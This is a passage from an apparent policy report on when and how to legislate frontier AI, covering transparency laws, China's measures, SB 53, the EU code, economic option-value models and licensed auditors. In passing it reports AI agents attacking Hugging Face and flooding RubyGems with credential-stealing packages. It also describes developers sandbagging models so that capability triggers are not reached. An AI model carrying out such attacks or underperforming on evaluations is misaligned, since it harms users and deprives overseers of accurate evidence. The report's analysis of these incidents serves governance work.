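The rescue also postponed the harder task of writing new rules for banks. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, and regulators then had to write hundreds more rules. A transparency law is more like Dodd-Frank than like the rescue, because it requires companies to change what they do and officials to check that they have.

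### China's measures on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023, little more than four months after ChatGPT's release. Public comments closed on 10 May (Future of Privacy Forum, *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, 2023). The regulator adopted the rules as the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) on 23 May, less than two weeks later. Six other government bodies agreed to the measures, which took effect on 15 August.

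The final text of China's generative AI measures was noticeably softer than the draft. Among other provisions, officials dropped a restriction on profiling users and a duty to check their real identities, according to Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They also relaxed the requirement that training data be true and accurate, according to Hogan Lovells' *China finalizes generative AI regulation*. Even a short consultation can evidently change a text, at least where companies and officials both want the industry to grow.

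Concentrated authority saved China a lot of time on its generative AI measures, which are a binding regulation and so did not need a legislature's vote. A full AI law was going to take longer, even in China. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* reported that a first draft was not expected until late 2024.

The four-month figure also leaves out years of earlier work. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) describes how worries about deepfakes moved through the Chinese bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020, while regulators issued stopgap rules and asked technical bodies to study the options. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media followed. When ChatGPT appeared, officials already had a template for regulating it and people who knew how to use that template.

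The drawback of this approach is that officials have to keep writing new rules. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher quoted in the 311 Institute's *China races to lay down new laws to deal with generative AI*, considers it precise but sees its "piecemeal nature" as the weakness. The word "interim" in the measures' title suggests that the regulator expected to revise them. The measures also exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they would not reveal what a company does with a model internally. No opposition party or independent court could block the measures, which helped to make them quick but also left nobody able to challenge the censorship duties they contain.

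### Who pays for delay

Companies that wanted to fly drones lost money every month the FAA was late, because the agency treated commercial flights as forbidden without its permission. Berg's colleagues had stopped their experiments and wanted guidelines so they could resume them. In 2008, people with pensions could see how much the House's first vote had cost them. The email rule has lasted far longer than any of these delays, and the people it hurts are mostly under investigation and may not know that anyone has read their messages.

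Frontier AI is closer to the email case. Developers can keep training and releasing models without a transparency law, so delay harms them little while the public bears the risk. The main exception is that developers have a reason to want a federal law soon if it would preempt state laws.

During the 2008 crisis, legislators could also see the Dow fall within hours of a failed vote. No index measures how much more dangerous AI becomes with each month of delay, so a legislature that waits for an equally clear signal may not get one.

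The recombinant DNA pause is probably the weakest comparison, though the most tempting. AI developers depend on investors and customers who generally want new models soon, and no public body funds enough of their work to enforce guidelines the way the NIH could. An AI company that pauses also risks losing its business, whereas the academics Berg's committee asked to pause risked losing a scientific race.

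Someone who expects slow progress in AI should worry most about the email case. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, like the 180-day line, is a number based on the technology of its day, and Congress has kept the 180-day line long after its own committees stopped believing it made sense. If timelines are short, the drone rules are more worrying, because at the pace of the small-drone rule, the main rule under a federal AI law passed in July 2027 would take effect in January 2032.

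## Whether to legislate early or wait for evidence

Legislators deciding when to regulate AI face an evidence dilemma. The 180-day email rule is a reason to understand AI better before writing anything into statute, but the drone rules are a reason to start now, because an agency may need four years to finish its rules. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting early can entrench an ineffective policy. The choice is harder than usual for frontier AI because nobody knows how long a legislature can safely wait.

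### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies the financial concept of a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company that can delay building a factory until it knows the demand has a valuable option, which it gives up when it starts to build. Rinehart thinks a legislature similarly can act now or wait until it knows more, so the benefits of an early law have to outweigh the law's direct costs plus the value of being able to wait.

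Rinehart also denies that waiting leaves AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, besides consumer protection law, product recalls and past court cases. He argues that catastrophic risks should be handled at the federal level, and that "detection is more important than prevention". His point about detection partly supports the case for legislating early, since a law that requires test results and incident reports is mostly a means of detection.

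The option to wait is worth more if a bad law is hard to repeal. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that companies build compliance departments and business models around a statute and then have a reason to defend it. They compare detailed AI statutes to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". Their best example is California's flammability rule for furniture, which became a de facto national standard and spread the use of flame-retardant chemicals before people understood how they harmed health.

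Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the courts. Judges can apply old principles such as negligence and defective design to new facts, and lawsuits bring out evidence about what went wrong. But a court needs a plaintiff who has already suffered harm, and SB 53 mostly addresses harms that nobody has suffered yet. Dickinson and Frazier accept that a truly novel risk may need a narrow, temporary statute, but they doubt that legislators will include the expiry date and reviews it would need.

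Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, objects on political grounds that a law against future dangers creates paperwork immediately but benefits nobody for years. To pass one, advocates have to describe the dangers vividly, and their qualifications don't reach ministers. If the dangers don't appear when predicted, officials are less likely to believe the next warning. He thinks this happened with claims that AI would help people make pathogens. He would have put the effort into government AI safety institutes, which build expertise and meet less resistance.

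Leicht expects medium-sized harms to come before the very large ones and to persuade people that regulation is needed. He concedes that his argument is weaker if no such warning arrives. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of warning he had in mind, and California recommended tougher rules four months later. But no law required OpenAI to disclose the attack. AI safety institutes have also proved easier to weaken than he hoped. In 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the American institute's name.

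The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is more time than the short forecasts suggest. A slide in Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Before a new capability changes the economy, companies have to turn it into products, reorganise their work around it and deal with regulation.

That forecast is a weaker argument for waiting than it first appears. A later essay, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, separates the argument about slow economic change from the question of misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a workforce. Against misuse it recommends *resilience*, which means spreading defences across society so that no single barrier has to hold, and it calls for governments to invest heavily in this now. The original essay,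 Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and warns that drastic measures could backfire. Together, the essays offer good reasons to oppose early restrictions on AI but little reason to oppose early disclosure.

### The case for acting early

Legislators can repeal a bad law, however slowly, but they cannot undo an epidemic or recall a model after thousands of people have copied its weights. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and "potentially irreversible harms". Rinehart's option loses its value if the harm happens before the legislature uses it. Both sides want to avoid a mistake they can't reverse, but they disagree about whether the law or the technology is harder to undo.

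Bommasani and colleagues also define evidence more widely, counting modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of comparable technologies as well as harms that have already occurred. They cite the early internet to argue that initial choices in design and governance shape a system for decades. Dickinson and Frazier make a similar argument about statutes, but it applies equally to not legislating, because companies will also build their businesses around the absence of rules.

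The main argument for starting with transparency is that AI companies hold much of the missing evidence, and waiting does not make it public. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* argues that published safety frameworks and test results would help policymakers decide whether they need to regulate further. Anthropic already publishes such documents, so the rule it recommends would require little change from it.

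Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, agree that keeping options open is valuable and conclude that governments should spend money to do it. They want governments to "prepare to regulate" by hiring experts, collecting reports from developers, protecting whistleblowers and learning to test models. They argue that this capacity takes years to build, so a government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Their argument assumes only a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, which many people with long timelines would accept.

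They say that these measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. That is plausible for a quarterly report but optimistic for the whole list, which includes mandatory government testing of models before release. A test that delays a release by two months could cost a developer a great deal.

Opinion has moved towards acting early. Görgen (2026) reports in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now" in July. The statement is only four sentences long, so it is little help in choosing between a disclosure law and something stricter.

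### A worked example

Suppose a serious risk from AI is real with probability 0.2. If it is real, a law that applies in time prevents 100 units of harm. The law costs *c* in the same units. A legislature that waits a year will learn whether the risk is real and will legislate only if it is. But the dangerous capability may arrive during that year, with probability *q*, in which case the law is too late.

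Acting now is worth 0.2 × 100 − c, or 20 − c.

Waiting is worth 0.2(1 − q)(100 − c).

By waiting, the legislature saves the cost of the law in the 80% of cases where the risk is not real. It loses the benefit of the law if the risk is real and the capability comes first. The two choices are equally good when

q = 4c / (100 − c).

| Cost of the law, c | Value of acting now | Acting now wins if q exceeds |
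|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4% |
| 5 | 15 | 21% |
| 10 | 10 | 44% |
| 15 | 5 | 71% |

Passing a low-cost law early takes much less confidence in short timelines because waiting saves little. If a disclosure duty costs 1, a legislator who sees a 10% chance (*q*) of the capability arriving within the year should pass it now. If a restriction costs 5, the same legislator should wait. Clark's forecast for 2027 would put *q* near 30%, enough to justify both laws, while the expert panel's figures put it under 2% a year. At that level, even the disclosure duty isn't worth passing early, because it would have to cost less than about 0.4.

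### Where the example goes wrong

The table assumes that every law averts the same harm, which overstates the case for disclosure, since reports protect people only indirectly. If a disclosure law costs 1 and averts only 20, *q* has to exceed 21%, the same threshold as for a restriction that costs 5 and averts 100. The threshold depends on a law's cost relative to its benefit, so a low-cost law that averts very little harm can be harder to justify than an expensive one that averts much more.

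Disclosure can also improve the next decision, a benefit the example leaves out. For a legislature considering the restriction that costs 5, knowing for certain whether the risk is real would be worth 4, because it would avoid that cost in the 80% of cases where the restriction is unnecessary. If the capability does not arrive first, a disclosure law costing 1 therefore covers its cost when it raises the chance of learning the truth within the year by at least 25 percentage points. If the restriction costs 10, the information is worth 8, and 12.5 points are enough. People who fear that strict AI laws would be very expensive therefore have a good reason to want disclosure first.

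Twenty-five points in a year is still a lot to ask of a law as narrow as SB 53.

The example counts the loss from a mistaken law only once. Suppose instead that the disclosure law turns out to be unnecessary and legislators take nine more years to repeal it, with a loss of 1 each year. Acting now is then worth 11.8 instead of 19, and *q* has to exceed about 40% instead of 4%. This is the most serious objection to passing light laws early. A sunset clause would answer much of it, if legislators let the law expire.

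A law can become more expensive after it passes. Dickinson and Frazier expect fixed compute thresholds to cover many more models than their drafters intended, and legislators may add duties. But waiting can also raise costs. If companies build their products around weak safeguards in the meantime, the restriction that costs 5 today might cost 10 next year. Acting now would then be the better choice if *q* exceeded 17%, rather than 21%.

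The example assumes that a year is enough to settle whether the risk is real. If there is only an even chance of that, and the legislature would pass the law anyway if the question stayed open, *q* has to exceed only 12% for the restriction that costs 5. If the legislature learns nothing in that year, waiting has no advantage. Two economic models differ mainly in their assumptions about how people learn about the dangers of a new technology.

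### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology will eventually cause a disaster with probability μ. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage.

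If no disaster has happened, society gradually becomes more confident that none is coming:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if there is one to come. In the main numerical example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. One year without a disaster lowers μ to about 19%, and twenty such years lower it to about 8%. In the worked example above, by contrast, a single year was enough to learn the truth.

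A sector should switch to a new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, including the chance that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman apply the option value argument to delaying adoption of the technology, whereas Rinehart applies it to delaying legislation. We can't tell from theory alone which of them is right, because that depends on whether a mistaken law or a mistaken adoption would last longer.

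If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the possible damage also grows faster, and because a society with such good prospects loses little from a short delay. This holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. For smaller harms, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

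Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use according to the damage companies ignore, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The model is more reliable on the direction of the effects than on the number of years. It only works if the technology improves more slowly than society discounts the future (4% a year in the example), so it cannot describe the explosive growth that some short forecasts include. The planner also learns only as time passes and cannot speed up the learning, which is what a disclosure law is meant to do.

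Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, and that the more they use it, the sooner they find out. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and does damage of 4 if it is harmful, which has a probability of 30%. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. In the 70% of cases where AI is safe, the second period brings a benefit of 1. If second-period benefits are worth 90% as much as first-period ones, that adds 0.63 on average. Rapid adoption is then the best choice, even though on average it does more harm than good at first.

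This argument requires that society can withdraw the technology, and Gans finds that caution becomes worthwhile again if it can't. The argument therefore applies much better to an unreliable chatbot than to a model that anyone can download. It also assumes that the public learns from the technology's use. If a company uses a dangerous system only in its own research, outsiders may learn nothing however long they wait.

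### Kokotajlo and Ball agree on transparency

Just over two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about the bill, published a joint proposal in Time, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The article said that forecasts of AI's impact over the next decade ranged from an effect like word processing's to machines more capable than people. Both men were deeply uncertain which was right and worried that companies could build world-changing systems more or less in secret.

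They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

- A developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as its own safety plan defined one. A government institute could publish the news without naming the company.
- It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish its *safety cases*, the arguments for why its models will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed. No regulator would have to approve them.
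- Employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law would have protection, starting from the wording in SB 1047.

The worked example helps explain why they could agree. Someone who puts *q* at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support a law that costs little compared with the harm it averts, but they would disagree about a costly restriction.

California later enacted weaker versions of some of this in SB 53, which protects fewer whistleblowers and does not require companies to tell the public promptly about new capabilities they have internally. That omission matters most if timelines are short, because a few months of internal use then count for more.

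In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote a similar piece with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, which again supported transparency by developers, independent audits and a government able to track progress in AI. The two groups still disagreed about how fast AI would change the world. People who agree on a first step may also disagree about what should follow. A more recent proposal linked to Kokotajlo's work, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, discusses who should have real-time access to data centres as part of a deal between the United States and China. Few people with long timelines would think such a measure justified today.

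### The ten-year freeze on state laws

In spring 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz took up the idea in the Senate, where the text would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and taking federal broadband money. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, an account from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee, put the sum at $42 billion.

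Supporters of the freeze on state AI laws wanted to spare companies a patchwork of conflicting rules and feared losing ground to China. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* that June that he understood those motives but thought the freeze "far too blunt an instrument". According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he believed AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off". He argued that a freeze without a federal plan would stop states from acting and put no national policy in place of their laws. He suggested a national transparency standard, which would help Congress see whether it needed to do more. The standard could then replace similar state laws.

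His objection is sound even on moderate forecasts. A freeze that began in July 2025 would have lasted until mid-2035, and the hypothetical forecaster in the first section gave her capability a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The value of waiting for evidence doesn't support such a freeze either, because waiting is useful only if legislators can act on the evidence when it arrives. A defender of the freeze could reply that Congress would have kept its own power to legislate, but Congress had no frontier bill ready.

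Amodei's argument about speed probably did little to defeat the freeze. The Republicans who broke with their party worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium* (2025). Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a compromise, which Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes as a five-year freeze that exempted certain state laws. Blackburn then withdrew her support, saying the wording could still let technology companies exploit children and artists, Hendrix (2025) reports in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

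On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. SB 53 became law less than three months later.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, and that he expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position. A year earlier he had said that disclosure would help Congress decide whether to go further than transparency, but he called for these powers before Congress had passed a disclosure law.

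## Rules that can change without a new statute

Legislators who act early will get some details wrong. In the last section's example, a light disclosure law was much harder to justify if repealing it took ten years. An *adaptive rule* makes mistakes easier to correct because its content can change without a new statute. Legislators have five main ways to write one.

| Design | Who or what makes the change | Evidence used | Time for one change | Main way it fails |
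|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | An agency | Technical studies, incidents | Three months to a year | The agency ignores the power or weakens the rule |
| Code outside the statute | Experts, companies and a regulator | Experience, public comments | Nine months for the EU's first code | Companies read it narrowly or don't sign |
| Automatic trigger | A test result or statistic | A measured capability or effect | None once the trigger fires | The test saturates, or developers game it |
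| Coverage by company | The company's own spending | Accounts and budgets | Up to a year | Cheap developers escape |
| Licensed assessors | Private organisations under a licence | Their own tests | Weeks, after years of preparation | Too few assessors, or assessors who please their clients |

### Letting an agency change the definitions

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10^25 operations, or add benchmarks to it, as algorithms and chips become more efficient. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, a regulation it writes itself after consulting experts from national governments. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. If drafting takes three to six months, a change should take between six months and a year.

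EU treaties let the Commission amend only the non-essential parts of a law in this way, and the AI Act lists those parts. The definition of a serious incident isn't on the list, although it needs amending. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for models.

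California's Department of Technology has a similar job, but only the Legislature can enact the changes it recommends. The department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, taking account of outside views, technological developments and international standards, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). If the first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, propose a lower threshold, an ordinary bill to adopt it would probably pass by September 2027 and take effect in January 2028. A bill can take effect immediately only with a two-thirds vote.

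So the European route may save only a few months. Its larger advantage is that Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but cannot amend it, whereas a California bill to lower the threshold would let opponents try to change the rest of SB 53.

How much a few months matter depends on the pace of progress. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A threshold that was right when officials proposed it would, if left unchanged, be too high by a factor of 1.7 after six months, 3 after a year, and 27 after three years. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that even regular updates by experts can keep a compute threshold useful, because training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability wherever the threshold is set.

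LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to be able to add kinds of reportable incident by regulation. Under the state's ordinary procedure, an agency must take comments for at least 45 days, and a state legal office can then spend 30 working days on its review, so the minimum is about three months. If the agency hears about an incident, that is quick enough for it to learn from that incident before the next one.

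An agency can also use such a power to weaken a law. A government hostile to regulation could raise a threshold until no developer met it. To prevent this, legislators could let the agency extend coverage on its own but require a new statute to reduce it. But coverage that proved too broad would then be hard to undo, which is what Dickinson and Frazier fear about early statutes.

Companies also have reason to dislike changing definitions. Penalties under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), so a developer needs to know well in advance that a new rule covers it. A fixed notice period of three months, the time California gave companies to prepare for all of SB 53, would address most of that concern.

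### Why Congress needs the power more than California

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that SB 53 can work without agency updates. California's Legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, so it can probably amend the Act when it needs to. Amending a federal law can take years, even when there is general agreement that it needs changing. The group therefore wants any federal statute to let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers, what a safety framework must contain and which incidents developers must report.

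The 180-day email rule supports this argument, since it is still in the statute ten years after the House voted 419–0 to remove it. Preemption strengthens the argument, because if Congress displaces the state laws and then fails to update its own, it will also have stopped state legislatures that could have acted sooner.

The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate power to an agency only if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court struck down two delegations on this ground in 1935, but it upheld a broad one as recently as June 2025, so a power to revise a compute threshold would very likely survive. The more practical risk is that courts would read the power narrowly. Federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024, and they expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency settles a question of great economic importance.

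An agency that stretched the term "frontier model" to cover an unforeseen kind of system could lose in court after years of litigation. It would be in a much stronger legal position changing a number that the statute expressly allows it to change. Congress should therefore name what an agency may change, but legislators can name only the parts they expect to go out of date. The EU's list, for example, includes the compute threshold but not the definition of a serious incident.

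### The European code of practice

The Code of Practice took a little over nine months to write, from the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 to publication in July 2025. The AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage reviews of the code "as appropriate" but sets no timetable. Revising one chapter should take less time than writing the whole code did.

A developer that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, must still obey the Act but has to show compliance another way. LawAI points out that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines on the same rules bind companies or courts. They matter because the Commission is the only enforcer. It plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code and promises them "increased trust".

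The Hugging Face attack was an early test of this arrangement. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack, and "property" appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report it.

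But the code and guidelines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, and the guidelines give cyberattacks as an example. OpenAI, which had signed the code, told the AI Office about the attack. The code, which was written in nine months, therefore covered an event that the definitions in both the AI Act and SB 53 probably missed. The code may not have been why OpenAI reported the attack, since the company also disclosed it publicly.

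Reporting of other incidents has been worse. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that unclear wording is partly why.

It is also unclear whether the duty applies to a model that a company has not put on the European market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal. LawAI thinks the duty arose more naturally from GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack, since OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident. An attack carried out entirely by unreleased models might fall outside the rules, and new guidelines could not settle the question if a court read the Act narrowly.

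### Duties that start automatically

A legislature can also pass a law now that applies only when AI reaches a stated capability or has a stated effect. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes sets of such laws. One would add unemployment benefits or raise taxes on the rich if job losses mounted, and another would improve sick leave and cut corporate subsidies if employment grew. Controls on AI models would tighten as the models became more powerful.

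This should appeal to people with long timelines, because a duty that never starts costs companies very little. The last section's example gives a rough measure of the benefit. A restriction there cost 5 units and averted 100 units of harm if the risk was real, which had a probability of 0.2, so passing it at once was worth 15. Suppose that a trigger starts the same restriction only when the risk is real, and does so in time with probability *r*. Its value is

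0.2 × r × (100 − 5) = 19r.

The trigger is better than acting at once if *r* exceeds about 79%. If it also fires by mistake in a quarter of the cases where there is no risk, the false alarms add an average loss of 1 unit, and the threshold rises to 84%. A trigger is therefore worth having only if it is very reliable.

METR's time horizon shows how hard that is. At the end of 2025, a legislature could have required an outside assessment before any developer used a model for its own AI research, starting once METR measured a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. The longest horizon was then about six hours, so the trigger was 2.7 doublings away. The duty would begin after about eleven months if the horizon doubled every four months, and after about nineteen if it doubled every seven.

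At the faster rate, however, models would have passed the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks in under six months. There would then have been no reliable evidence that a model had reached the trigger until METR built harder tasks. A 12-hour trigger would have stayed within the range the tasks could measure, but it was only one doubling away. The duty would have begun in four to seven months, so the legislature could have achieved much the same by choosing a date.

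The statute would also have to specify the success rate, because horizons at 80% success are much shorter, and include a rule for measurement error. If the true horizon could be half or twice the measured one, the trigger could fire four months early or late at the faster doubling rate.

Those problems arise even if everyone is honest. A developer that wants to avoid the duty could give the model less time to reason during the test, submit a weaker version, train it to do badly on that kind of task, or decline to test at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that attaching legal duties to dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, while the public still depends on developers for most of what it knows. They add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

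Legislators could make the test harder to game by requiring it on a fixed schedule, using an outside tester with secret tasks, and treating an untested model as if it had crossed the threshold. They could also set a latest date for the duty to start, whatever the test shows. But someone would still need the power to replace a test that had stopped working, so an automatic trigger for a fast-moving capability also requires delegation.

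Triggers based on effects are harder for a developer to manipulate. The United States has long used one for extended unemployment benefits, which start in a state when the unemployment rate among insured workers is at least 5% and at least 20% above its average for the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer 20% above the earlier average, so in December 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead. These triggers also work only after the effect has occurred, which is acceptable for job losses but much less so for an epidemic.

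Skladany thinks automatic laws would give companies more certainty, because they would know in advance which events trigger which rules. The METR example partly supports this, since a developer would have known exactly what the duty was but could not have predicted its start date to within eight months.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Bank products change quickly, so American law often bases regulation on the size and character of the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan would treat frontier developers the same way. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose another figure, or count only spending on computing power.

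A company's budget changes more slowly than its technology, and legislators without technical training can understand it. The spending test would also cover well-funded laboratories with few customers, which SB 53's revenue test largely misses. Because planned spending counts, the law could cover such a laboratory in its first year of heavy spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also change developers' duties. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, so somebody has to decide when a modification is substantial. Under their approach, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability in any of its systems, and between those reports whenever it made a decision likely to add one. The law could also cover dangers that do not come from a single model, such as hundreds of small models working together, the theft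 of a valuable training method, or sabotage by an employee.

SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Public information does not confirm whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was above that threshold. If it was below, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the model's conduct, even under a much wider definition of an incident. LawAI recommends requiring frontier developers to report qualifying incidents involving any of their foundation models, including those still in training. According to a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act also ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research.

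A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think this would work for long, because courts and regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and there are only five to ten American firms at the frontier to watch.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below the limit. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier, and computing prices stay the same, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. They admit that they have no very good answer to such a spread, beyond investing heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure.

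Company-based coverage suits short timelines because if a dangerous capability appears within the next few years, one of the biggest spenders will probably have it first. Over ten or fifteen years, company-based coverage would need a second rule for developers that spend less.

### Licensing private assessors

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a private body, approved by the government, that assesses an AI developer's models or safety measures. The law sets the goal and the assessor chooses the tests, so the tests can change in weeks. The FRONTIER Act would license such organisations to judge whether each very large developer's safety framework is adequate, without writing detailed technical standards into law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this keeps the bill flexible. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored California's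 version, expects competing assessors to keep improving their methods, with the government able to revoke the licences of any that do poor work.

Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing them. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The main legal incentive to do so is that a court hearing a claim for harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

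The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have opened the register in 2027.

*US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) gives SB 813 as an example of a law that goes out of date almost immediately. That criticism would be fair if SB 813 prescribed particular tests, but it prescribes none and tells the agency to keep reviewing its criteria. Its weakness is that little happens for several years. An IVO's first annual report to the Legislature is due no sooner than twelve months after the IVO is designated, so the reports will probably start in 2029.

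Illinois's audits start before California's register opens, and the auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter in which business groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The shortage is real, although the groups had an interest in saying so because they were opposing an auditing bill.

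If ten developers each needed eight assessors for three months, twice a year, 40 full-time assessors would be enough. But they would need the skills that the developers are hiring for, at salaries a small auditing firm could not match. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they are auditing it. The earlier version would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, which would have protected better against lenient reports.

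Payment raises the same worry, because SB 813 lets a developer pay its assessor at market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Credit rating agencies worked on similar terms before 2008 and still gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities, partly because the banks that paid them could take their business elsewhere. Competition between assessors, which Fathom counts as a strength, could have the same effect. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, which would make an assessor's income depend less on satisfying its client.

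The government also needs enough expertise to tell a good assessor from a bad one. BSA, a software industry group, complained that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for an IVO and leaves the agency to work them out. An earlier draft gave the task to a seven-member commission, but the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Legislators dropped the commission, and the agency must convene working groups of engineers and safety experts instead.

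These measures are expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of AI computation, according to Albergotti, because people can't read that much agent activity without AI. OpenAI paid for it. A $5 million budget would cover the computation for about twelve such investigations a year and leave almost nothing for salaries.

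Anthropic's proposal would require independent evaluation within six months of a law's enactment. Only METR and a few similar groups could do that work now, and they would have to start before anyone had agreed on standards. Waiting for the register would mean better-defined rules and more auditors. But Clark's forecast implies a 60% chance that an AI will have trained its own successor by the time the register has to open, while the expert panel's figures imply about a 3% chance of AGI by then. A legislature that takes Clark's forecast seriously could provisionally approve the existing groups, require developers to use them, and tighten the criteria as more assessors appear.

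## Laws with an expiry date

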